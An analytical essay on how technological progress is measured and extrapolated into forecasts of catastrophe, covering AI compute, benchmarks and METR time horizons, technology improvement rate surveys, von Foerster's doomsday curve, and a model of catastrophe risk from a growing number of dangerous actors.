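Most existential worry about nanotechnology originates in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build objects molecule by molecule and might be able to copy themselves. Measures of progress towards such machines could include how many atoms a device can place correctly in an hour, or how large an object it can build to an exact atomic plan. IBM researchers spelled their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, but the field has never agreed on a performance measure for comparing that feat with later ones.

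Analysts measure progress in nanotechnology by counting papers and patents. Mihail Roco reported in *The Long View of Nanotechnology Development* (2011) that papers rose from about 18,000 in 2000 to 65,000 in 2008, or 17% a year, and patent applications from about 1,200 to 12,800, or 34% a year. According to a Chinese white paper reported by Xinhua in 2025, over a million nanotechnology patents were granted worldwide between 2000 and 2025, 43% of them Chinese.

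These counts are almost useless for judging the danger. Nanotechnology usually means work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, so the totals include sunscreens, coatings, battery materials and drug capsules. A new sunscreen counts as much as a working molecular assembler. If the number of papers on building with atomic precision rose from ten to a hundred in a year, a total of 65,000 papers would grow by 0.14%. The total can also grow without any change in what people can make. Governments began funding nanotechnology heavily around 2000, which gave chemists and materials scientists a reason to use the word for work they were already doing.

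### Robotics

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 542,000 newly installed industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.66 million in use, 9% more than a year earlier. Yearly installations have hardly changed since 2021, so the number of robots in use is at a record high, but its growth is barely accelerating.

The Federation's figure measures factory automation. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat programmed movements in a space arranged for them, so a country can install thousands without coming any closer to machines that act on their own. The count excludes military drones, the machines most likely to worry someone concerned about autonomous weapons. It also treats every robot alike, so it would stay the same even if a software update allowed a million existing arms to handle unfamiliar objects.

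Measures of dexterity and autonomy would be more relevant but are much harder to standardise. Laboratories report how often their robots succeed at folding clothes or assembling parts, but each uses its own robots, objects and criteria for success. A natural measure of autonomy is how long a machine operates before a person has to intervene. California collected such figures from companies testing driverless cars, but a company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads.

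### AI: computing, loss and combined scores

The oldest regular measure of AI progress is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, some 1,600 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

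Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so developers must spend at least three times as much each year to make up the rest. Growth in training compute could therefore slow because investors won't keep increasing their spending, even if research continues at the same pace. Training compute also doesn't measure improvements in training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

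A more direct measure of an AI model is its loss on text it has not seen, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word or symbol. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Between 2022 and early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This is striking evidence of acceleration, but it comes from one company, one kind of text and less than a year of new data. It also doesn't show that models are gaining abilities seven times as fast, because a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

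Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure abilities directly. Since any one benchmark covers a narrow range, Epoch AI combines dozens of them into its Capabilities Index. The index assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ depends on the gap between the model's capability $C_m$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$:

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

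$\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. The ratings of two models can then be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores connect their benchmarks. When models reach the top of an old benchmark, newer and harder benchmarks continue the series.

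According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, progress on the index has been roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration on three metrics, but mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately focused on these subjects, which are easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much. The index also has no natural unit. A rise of ten points means that models answer more of the harder questions, but the formula does not relate those points to the ability to carry out an attack or run a laboratory.

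The newest estimates also depend on what companies disclose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that progress on the index at the AI developer Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

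### How METR computes the time horizon

METR's best-known measure does have a natural unit. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

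$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system succeeds at 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

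A two-hour time horizon means that an AI system succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. The system itself usually finishes much faster. METR's human testers come to each task without knowing the project, as a new freelancer would, so an employee who knows it well would need less than two hours for the same work. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

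In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228, gave a doubling time of 131 days, or just over four months, for models released since 2023. Part of the change came from the new tasks, since the old set had given 165 days for the same period. On the new set, the estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old set and 89 on the new one.

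Measuring tasks by how long they take people may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold rise, to five hours, is much harder. The best models passed through this range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour. This probably explains some of the apparent acceleration after 2023.

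It is unlikely to explain all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, nine months after Sonnet 3.7. That is 2.4 doublings from Sonnet 3.7's horizon, or one every 3.7 months, all above the easy stretch. The calculation uses only two models, and the plausible range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, but even 170 minutes would imply a doubling time of about six months.

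METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions behind these estimates, for instance by taking account of people who had tried a task and failed. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is because, if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the growth rate. Suppose that METR measures a horizon rising from 1 hour to 40, but the 40-hour tasks really take only 20 hours. The true rise is then 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.4.

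### How models outgrow their tests

METR's method works only if a system fails at some of the tasks. If a system completes every task and the longest takes 30 hours, a curve with a horizon of 100 hours fits the results almost as well as one with a horizon of 1,000 hours. In the January 2026 set, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

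Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete nearly all the tasks in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that it could complete 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that it was unclear whether progress had sped up, because nobody could say how much better the model was than earlier ones. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

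The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 became obsolete even faster. It places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

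A fixed test like this is informative only in the middle of its range. In March it could hardly distinguish between leading models because all of them scored close to zero. On the adapted setup it can no longer show any improvement. The speed of the rise from 1% to 100% between those dates depends on how difficult the designers made the test and how widely the difficulty of its environments varied, so it need not mean an enormous leap in ability. Scores on a test whose environments are all equally hard will go from near zero to near 100% after a small gain in ability. The 30-percentage-point gap between the two setups shows how much a score depends on the software around a model, so comparisons over time have to use the same setup.

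Test designers respond by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new set in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold each year. The forum post that calculated the same pace earlier in 2026 predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of one by November. However, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, which makes an error that grows with task length a more serious possibility.

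METR also added tasks that a computer cannot grade. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, though. The best result on test design was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it used five separate difficult tasks, which give a fuller picture of a model but no single number to plot.

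Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam calculates 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, using data the companies published on how well their models handle tasks from their own staff. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is imperfect because the longer horizons are conversions from Epoch AI's index, and because some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the measured horizon. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening, since a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts imply. If that continues, the pace of progress on tasks with checkable answers will be a poor guide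 to the pace of AI in general.

### How fast most technologies improve

To judge whether these curves are typical, someone has to measure the rest of technology as well. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted about five million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 technologies. Long records of measured performance existed for only 30. Among those 30, the technologies that improved fastest tended to have patents at the crossroads of the citation network, on many of the paths that link earlier inventions to later ones. Singh and colleagues turned this relation into a formula and applied it to the rest:

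$$k \approx e^{6.22X - 4.97}$$

Here $X$ is the average centrality of a technology's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $k$ is the technology's rate of improvement. A statistical correction, not included here, raises $k$ somewhat. Performance grows as $e^{kt}$, so the doubling time is $\ln 2 / k$. A centrality of 0.5 gives a $k$ of about 15% a year, and 0.7 gives 54%.

The average technology improves by 19% a year, doubling in 3.6 years, but a few very fast ones pull the average up. More than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improve faster than computer chips, which improve by 36.5% a year, and most of those 201 involve software or telecommunications. The fastest is software for managing networks, at 229% a year, and the slowest is mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, at 1.9%.

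These estimates are predictions from 30 cases, and Singh and colleagues note that software and clinical medicine have rarely had their own performance records. The fastest rates are therefore among the least certain. The study also found that the number of patents in a technology explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates. A field can accumulate patents quickly while its products improve slowly, so the patent counts used to measure progress in nanotechnology may be misleading.

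Smil found much slower improvement in the technologies that meet modern life's physical needs. American maize yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of indoor lighting rose by 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014, and the energy needed to make a ton of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Most of the technologies he examined improve by 1.5% to 3% a year, which means doubling in 23 to 47 years.

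The two surveys give different rates of progress even for the same kind of machine. Singh and colleagues estimate that internal combustion engines improve by 14% a year, while Smil finds that the fuel efficiency of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014. Part of the reason is that an engine can become lighter, cleaner or more powerful without using less fuel, and fuel efficiency has physical limits. Smil also chose his examples to show that much of technology improves slowly. But both surveys support the conclusion that Moore's law is exceptional and that its rate is a bad estimate of the pace of technology as a whole.

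### The bias in choosing the fastest curves

The curves cited as evidence of rapid progress became famous because they were steep. Someone who treated the twenty fastest of the 1,757 technologies in Singh and colleagues' list as a representative sample would conclude that technology improves by 183% a year. Even if all twenty figures were accurate, that estimate would be nearly ten times the true average for the list.

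Measuring technological progress by a field that has recently grown fast also distorts forecasts. Between 1900 and 1958, the speed of intercontinental travel rose from 35 km/h, for an ocean liner, to 885 km/h, for a Boeing 707. Smil calculates a growth rate of 5.6% a year, much higher than for most of his other examples. An observer in 1958 who used transport as the leading indicator and extended the curve would have expected airliners to reach nearly 20,000 km/h by 2014, but they still fly at about the speed of the 707. A field that has recently done much better than others has usually had some temporary advantage, so its growth is likely to slow in the following decades. For the same reason, people who revisit a field once famous for its growth will tend to find stagnation, even when other fields are now advancing rapidly.

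Some measures are also quoted more than others within each field. Writers on biotechnology cite the price of reading DNA more often than the price of writing it, and the best-known AI chart uses a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers rather than an 80% success rate on office work. In both cases, the lesser-known measure shows less progress and is closer to the ability that worries people.

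A single technology could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, so the average pace of improvement in maize yields and steel furnaces matters little if AI is advancing dangerously fast. That justifies choosing fields because they are dangerous, before looking at their growth rates, but not choosing them by speed. The twenty fastest technologies on the list include systems for delivering video, placing advertisements and taking prepayments. Choosing by speed would also leave out the enzyme reactions that biologists use to make, detect and copy biological molecules, which improve by an estimated 5.6% a year, far below the average.

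## From a growth curve to a date or a probability of catastrophe

Forecasting danger from a growth rate requires an assumption about what the growth leads to. Some writers extend a curve to the year in which it would become infinite and treat that year as a deadline. Others assume that growth increases the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, and calculate how long it will take before one of them does.

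### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that gave a date for doomsday: Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day, they calculated, the human population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They had fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, simplifies the curve to:

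$$N = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

Here $N$ is the population in year $t$, $t^*$ is 2027 and $C$ is about 215 billion. For 1960, 67 years before $t^*$, the formula gives 3.2 billion people. The true figure was about 3 billion.

This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. In exponential growth, the yearly increase is proportional to the quantity, so the doubling time stays the same and the quantity never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the quantity:

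$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N^2}{C}$$

A population twice as large adds four times as many people a year, so its percentage growth rate also doubles. The population doubles each time the number of remaining years halves. Starting in 1960, the first doubling should take about 33 years, the next about 17 and the one after that about 8. There would be infinitely many doublings before 2027. By the end of 2025, as Shendruk notes, the population should have been doubling every six months. Korotayev attributes the pattern to feedback between people and technology, in which more people produce more inventions and inventions allow the Earth to support more people.

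The feedback broke down almost as soon as the paper appeared. World population growth peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). Under the formula, growth would have reached 10% a year by 2017. In July 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by 0.83% a year (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026). At that rate, it would double in 84 years. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (IISD, *Global population to peak this century*).

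The total population stayed close to the curve for much longer than the growth rate did. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), thinks the equation's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993. Umpleby's list of replies to the paper includes one from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Anyone who tested the forecast against total population would have thought it was doing well a quarter of a century after the growth rate had peaked. A better test would have been whether the percentage growth rate was still rising, and by the 1970s it clearly wasn't.

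Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) made this clear when the paper came out. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). In Rocha's view, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth and to see that extrapolation fails in systems that can regulate themselves. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That margin runs into 2032, so strictly speaking the date isn't overdue yet. But it only allows for errors in fitting the curve, not for the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children, which is what happened.

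### Dates from lists of milestones

Korotayev found the same kind of curve in two lists of turning points in the history of life and technology. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made one of them famous, using 27 events that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled, from the first stars of the Milky Way to the internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up the other, which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev took the number of years between each event and the next and turned it into a rate. If 100 years separate two events, the rate is one hundredth of an event per year. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, the best fit is:

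$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

Here $y$ is the number of turning points per year. The formula gives about one per thousand years in AD 29, one per century in 1829, and an infinite rate in 2029. Panov's list gives nearly the same formula, with a date of 2027. Each curve explains 99.9% of the variation in its list. Korotayev had doubted the choice and dating of many events. He began to take the lists seriously when he saw how closely the curves agreed, because Modis and Panov had worked independently and shared no sources.

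The agreement could also arise because everyone knows recent history in more detail than ancient history. Suppose someone lists events that happened 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap after each event is 90% of the time between that event and today, so the rate of events follows a perfect hyperbola that becomes infinite today. A list with more detail about recent history will look roughly like this. The Modis–Kurzweil list has four entries for its first nine billion years and three for the twentieth century. A scholar who compiled a list the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity not long after 1500. Using different sources doesn't remove this bias. The 99.9% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred million across the list, and on that scale an event dated wrongly by a factor of two barely affects the fit.

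The predicted dates have moved as this explanation would suggest. Panov put the singularity in 2004, give or take 15 years. In his scheme each period is 2.67 times shorter than the one before, so if the last known gap is $L$ years, the remaining gaps add up to $L/1.67$. Turchin (2021) repeated the calculation in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* and got two dates, both of which have now passed. Panov's last two reference points, 1830 and 1950, gave 2021. Using 1991 (the end of the Cold War) and 2012 (the start of the boom in neural networks) instead gave the middle of 2024.

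Korotayev doesn't believe in the singularity either. He thinks the old pattern has to give way to a long slowdown, as it did for population, around 2027 or 2029, and that the slowdown actually began around 1973. His argument supports a slowdown. He holds that the rate of turning points rises in proportion to the number of people, and the constants in his two formulas imply one turning point for every 114 billion years of human life. At today's population of 8.3 billion, that would be one turning point about every 14 years, whereas Panov's curve implies nearly four a year by the middle of 2026.

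Turchin suggests that the feedback could continue if computers count as part of the population, since their number is still growing quickly. This is the strongest reason to keep considering hyperbolic growth. A new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a computer program can be copied in minutes, so AI that did research could restore the loop in which inventors produce more inventors. But the fitted curves contain no information about this, and predicting a date would require an estimate of how many people each computer counts as.

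The growth curves also don't show that a singularity would lead to a catastrophe. Turchin makes that link by analogy with an object falling into a black hole, which breaks up before it reaches the centre. He thinks the rapid changes before a singularity could similarly bring war or some other disaster several years before the singularity itself. That may be right, but it assumes that fast change is dangerous, so the resulting date can't be evidence for that assumption.

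### The people who could do it

Another approach is to consider how many people could cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, half-jokingly proposed a "Moore's law of mad science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The forum post *open problems in the law of mad science* takes the idea seriously but criticises it as vague. In its version of the law, the threshold drops by $x$ points every $y$ years. It is unclear whether $x$ and $y$ stay fixed, what determines them (the post's guess is mostly economic growth), or when in history the law began to apply.

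Even with Yudkowsky's numbers, the law doesn't behave like Moore's law, because as the IQ threshold falls steadily, the number of capable people takes longer and longer to double. Suppose that IQ scores follow the usual bell curve and that the threshold today is 160, which about 260,000 people in the world exceed. After 22 years and six months the threshold is 145, which 11 million people exceed, so the number has doubled about every four years. Over the next 15 points it doubles only every five and a half years, because each point nearer the middle of the curve adds a smaller percentage. IQ is also a strange thing to measure, since building an organism takes mostly time, money and skilled colleagues, as the Venter Institute's synthetic bacterium showed.

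It is simpler to count the actors who have access, meaning any person, laboratory or state that could set off a catastrophe. John Sotos did this in 2017 to explain why astronomers see no alien civilisations. In his model, as Shovelain and Turchin describe it, dangerous biotechnology is available to a fixed number of actors, and each has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The probability of catastrophe within $T$ years is:

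$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{nT}$$

Here $n$ is the number of actors and $p$ is each actor's yearly chance. Civilisations in Sotos's model typically last hundreds of years or about a thousand.

### The dangerous decade

Shovelain and Turchin object that no technological civilisation stands still like this. As equipment gets cheaper, more people can afford it. They therefore let the number of actors grow exponentially, from $a$ at the start to $ae^{kt}$ in year $t$:

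$$P = 1 - \prod_{t=0}^{T} (1-p)^{a e^{kt}}$$

The chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the chances of getting through each year. Falling prices may also bring in actors faster than one might expect. If wealth is distributed among potential buyers as it is among Americans, halving a price triples the number of people who can afford it.

In their worked table, with one actor at the start and a yearly chance of 0.00001, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years. They call this the "dangerous decade" and label it 2020 to 2030. The length of the rise comes from the model, but they chose the dates by labelling the tenth year of the calculation, where the table begins, as 2020. They mention that other starting conditions determine when the rise begins, and the draft doesn't estimate how many dangerous actors there were in 2020 or any other year.

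A second version also makes each actor more dangerous over time:

$$p(t) = b\,e^{c e^{dt}}$$

The reasoning is that a growing number of researchers keeps shortening the distance to a dangerous result. With the numbers that Shovelain and Turchin use, the probability of catastrophe goes from 2% to almost 100% in less than a year. This jump comes from their assumption that each actor's own yearly chance of causing a catastrophe rises from less than 0.02% to 37% within three years. A little later that chance passes 100%, which is impossible. Shovelain and Turchin concede that this is an oversimplification, since most actors would hold back from something almost sure to kill them.

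The draft is unfinished, and its authors say so in the text. In a note, they ask where the product in their formula comes from, and why they can't simply put the growing number of actors into Sotos's equation. They can't because this would count today's actors as if they had been there from the beginning. If there are 100 actors in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, they have had 700 chances to cause a catastrophe between them, while the shortcut gives 3 × 400, or 1,200. The worked table uses the shortcut, along with a growth rate that doubles the number of actors every 1.4 years, although the text says every two years. With both errors corrected, the probability of catastrophe takes just over sixteen years to rise from 1.4% to 98.7%, instead of ten.

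Other questions in the notes are whether each actor's chance needs a ceiling, which it does, and whether the probabilities of several kinds of catastrophe can simply be added. They can't, because two independent risks of 60% would add up to 120%. The combined probability is one minus the chance of escaping both, or 84%. Four question marks stand in place of a formula for a growing number of risks. The table also contains an unmarked mistake. It gives a fixed set of 100 actors a 95% chance of catastrophe after 100 steps, but the correct figure is 9.5%.

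Work on the draft of Shovelain and Turchin (2018) stopped that year. When it later appeared on an online forum, Turchin added that he now considered AI and war with billions of drones the overwhelming risks, but that the idea of "hyper-exponential" growth in cumulative risk still held.

### Spread against protection

The central idea survives the corrections. Suppose 100 actors each have a yearly chance of 0.00001 of causing an existential catastrophe, so that the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. These are made-up numbers, but they show how the model behaves:

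| Chance of catastrophe so far | Actors stay at 100 | Actors double every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 693 years | 16 years |
| 90% | 2,303 years | 19 years |

With a fixed number of actors, the danger is spread over many centuries. When the number doubles every two years, the cumulative probability of catastrophe goes from 10% to 90% in about nine years, so most of the danger falls within a single decade. The hazard rate doubles every two years throughout, but it starts so low that the early doublings add little risk. Shovelain and Turchin point out that adult death rates follow a similar pattern. Unlike the growth of catastrophic risk, however, the rise in death rates with age can be measured, because actuaries have millions of deaths to count.

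Permanently lowering each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe helps surprisingly little. If it were ten times lower, 0.000001 a year, the probability of catastrophe would reach 50% after 22 years instead of 16, because the number of actors grows tenfold in less than seven years. Shovelain and Turchin see this as an advantage because a poor guess about the starting conditions doesn't move the date much. But guesses about such a probability could easily be wrong by a factor of a million, which would move the date by 40 years.

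What helps is lowering each actor's chance continually. Better vaccines, screening of DNA orders or safer equipment might do this. Let the number of actors grow at rate $g$ and each actor's chance shrink at rate $s$, and let $h_0$ be the hazard rate at the start. The cumulative risk after $T$ years is then:

$$X = h_0\,\frac{e^{(g-s)T} - 1}{g-s}$$

If $g$ is larger than $s$, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. If $s$ is larger, the cumulative risk never exceeds $h_0/(s-g)$, however long the civilisation lasts. If the two are equal, the hazard rate stays flat. The next table keeps the 100 actors, doubling every two years, and changes only the speed of protection:

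| Each actor's chance halves every | Even odds of catastrophe after | Chance of catastrophe, ever |
|---|---|---|
| (never) | 16 years | 100% |
| 3 years | 38 years | 100% |
| 2.2 years | 99 years | 100% |
| 2 years | 693 years | 100% |
| 1.8 years | never reached | 2.6% |
| 1 year | never reached | 0.3% |

Dangerous technology spreads equally fast in every row. Anyone who measured only its doubling time would give all six worlds the same forecast, though one faces even odds of catastrophe within 16 years and another will probably never have one. Shortening the time protection takes to halve the danger from 2.2 years to 1.8 lowers the long-run chance of catastrophe from certainty to 2.6%. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the speed of progress whether catastrophe is certain in the long run unless they also measure protection, which varies a great deal from one technology to another.

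Shovelain and Turchin's own example of rapid spread illustrates this. The number of computer viruses grew a thousandfold in the 1980s, and by the 2010s about a million new pieces of malware appeared every day. Computers became more useful over the same decades because people kept improving the defences. Their model can represent these improvements only as a fall in $p$.

### Shared causes, limited numbers and small disasters

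The clean version still assumes that the actors are independent. They may not be, because one fact could determine the danger from all of them, such as whether any engineered pathogen can kill everyone. Suppose there is a 90% chance that none can, and a 10% chance that one can and each actor is ten times as dangerous as before. The average danger per actor is the same, but the probability of catastrophe after 16 years is now 10% instead of 50%. It never rises above 10%, because there is a 90% chance that extra actors make no difference. The model approaches certainty of catastrophe only if we are sure that the catastrophe is possible.

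Dependence can also increase the risk. Turchin and two colleagues have argued elsewhere that many actors might release many viruses at about the same time, and that together these could cause a global catastrophe even if none would do so alone. A model that counts only catastrophes caused by a single actor would leave out this risk.

Treating the actors as identical introduces less error than it seems to. When each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is small, the hazard rate is the sum of those chances, so a mixture of careful and careless laboratories is as dangerous as the same number of average ones. The assumption becomes a problem if the average chance changes as more actors join. The first to get access to a new technology are likely to be well-funded institutions with safety officers. The hazard rate will grow faster than the number of actors if later ones are more reckless, and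 more slowly if they are mostly students repeating harmless textbook exercises.

A bigger problem is that the doubling may stop. A technology can stop spreading because it remains difficult or expensive, as the flattening price of made-to-order genes suggests. A shortage of people wouldn't stop the doubling before the point of even odds, when there would be only about 24,000 actors. If the number of actors levelled off at 1,000, which it would reach in under seven years, even odds of catastrophe would come after 73 years instead of 16. Until the levelling off, the data would be the same in both cases.

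Shovelain and Turchin themselves question the assumption that nobody learns from small disasters. They cite Willard Wells's estimate that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones, and suggest that a smaller one might halt technology before the worst could happen. If a small disaster is always three times as likely as the final one, and the first small disaster removes the danger for good, the chance of ever reaching the final one drops from 100% to a still very high 25%, or to 33% if the ratio is two to one.

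They also depend on an extremely effective response. At three to one, there are even odds of the first small disaster within 13 years, by which time there would be about 8,100 actors. If governments then barred new actors but left the existing ones alone, the hazard rate would stay at 8.1% a year, and there would be even odds of catastrophe within another nine years. To reduce the risk much, people would have to take dangerous abilities away from those who already had them or make those abilities far less dangerous. Shovelain and Turchin propose something like this, a worldwide system that licenses a limited number of actors and monitors them, possibly with the help of AI.

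Their definition of a "smaller" disaster includes any that stops technological progress without causing extinction, even if civilisation can never recover. But a permanent collapse would itself be an existential catastrophe, so it can't count as protection against one.

### An early date for dangerous AI

Turchin also applied growth curves to AI alone. He wrote the first version of his paper in 2018, and the journal *Futures* published it in 2019 as *Assessing the Future Plausibility of Catastrophically Dangerous AI*. Reviewers had advised him to remove the specific dates, in case they encouraged governments to pursue AI. By 2021 he thought governments had already made up their minds, and he included the dates in an updated version.

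Turchin argues that safety planning should use the earliest plausible arrival date of dangerous AI, not the median estimate, just as an engineer needs to know how soon a bridge could collapse. If AI safety research is ready only by the median date, there is a 50% chance that it comes too late. Turchin defines the earliest plausible date as the point where the probability of arrival reaches 10%, and he concludes that this is before 2030. He considers AI dangerous if it could defeat people in most conflicts, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or run a state's surveillance and weapons, even if it is not more intelligent than people in every way. He also expects killing everyone to become easier as tools such as DNA synthesis improve, so less advanced AI would then be enough to pose the danger.

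Turchin supports the date with several kinds of evidence: trends in computing hardware, the growth of neural networks, surveys of experts, hyperbolic curves in history, and the argument that people asking when AI will arrive probably live near the end of the research. He calls these only partly independent, but they may be less independent than that, since the surveyed experts have seen the same trends. The hyperbolic curves include von Foerster's, which Turchin acknowledges had stopped working by the 1960s. The last argument can give very different dates. A simple version in 2018 gave a 50% chance of AI by 2085. Turchin then divided the remaining time by ten, because the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold, and got 2025.

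His numerical forecasts about AI have a mixed record:

- He wrote that a network with 100 trillion connections, or parameters, could be expected around 2024 if growth continued. That is about as many as the brain has synapses, on the low estimate. DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest openly released language models of that year, had 671 billion.
- He repeated a finding by OpenAI that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, and a conclusion that this would probably continue. Since then the doubling time has been five or six months.
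- He compared 2017 to 1939, when physicists saw that an atomic bomb was possible, and expected AI capable of runaway self-improvement in the early 2020s. It did not arrive then.
- He thought self-driving cars were probably the most direct route to near-human AI. Language models got much further, much sooner.

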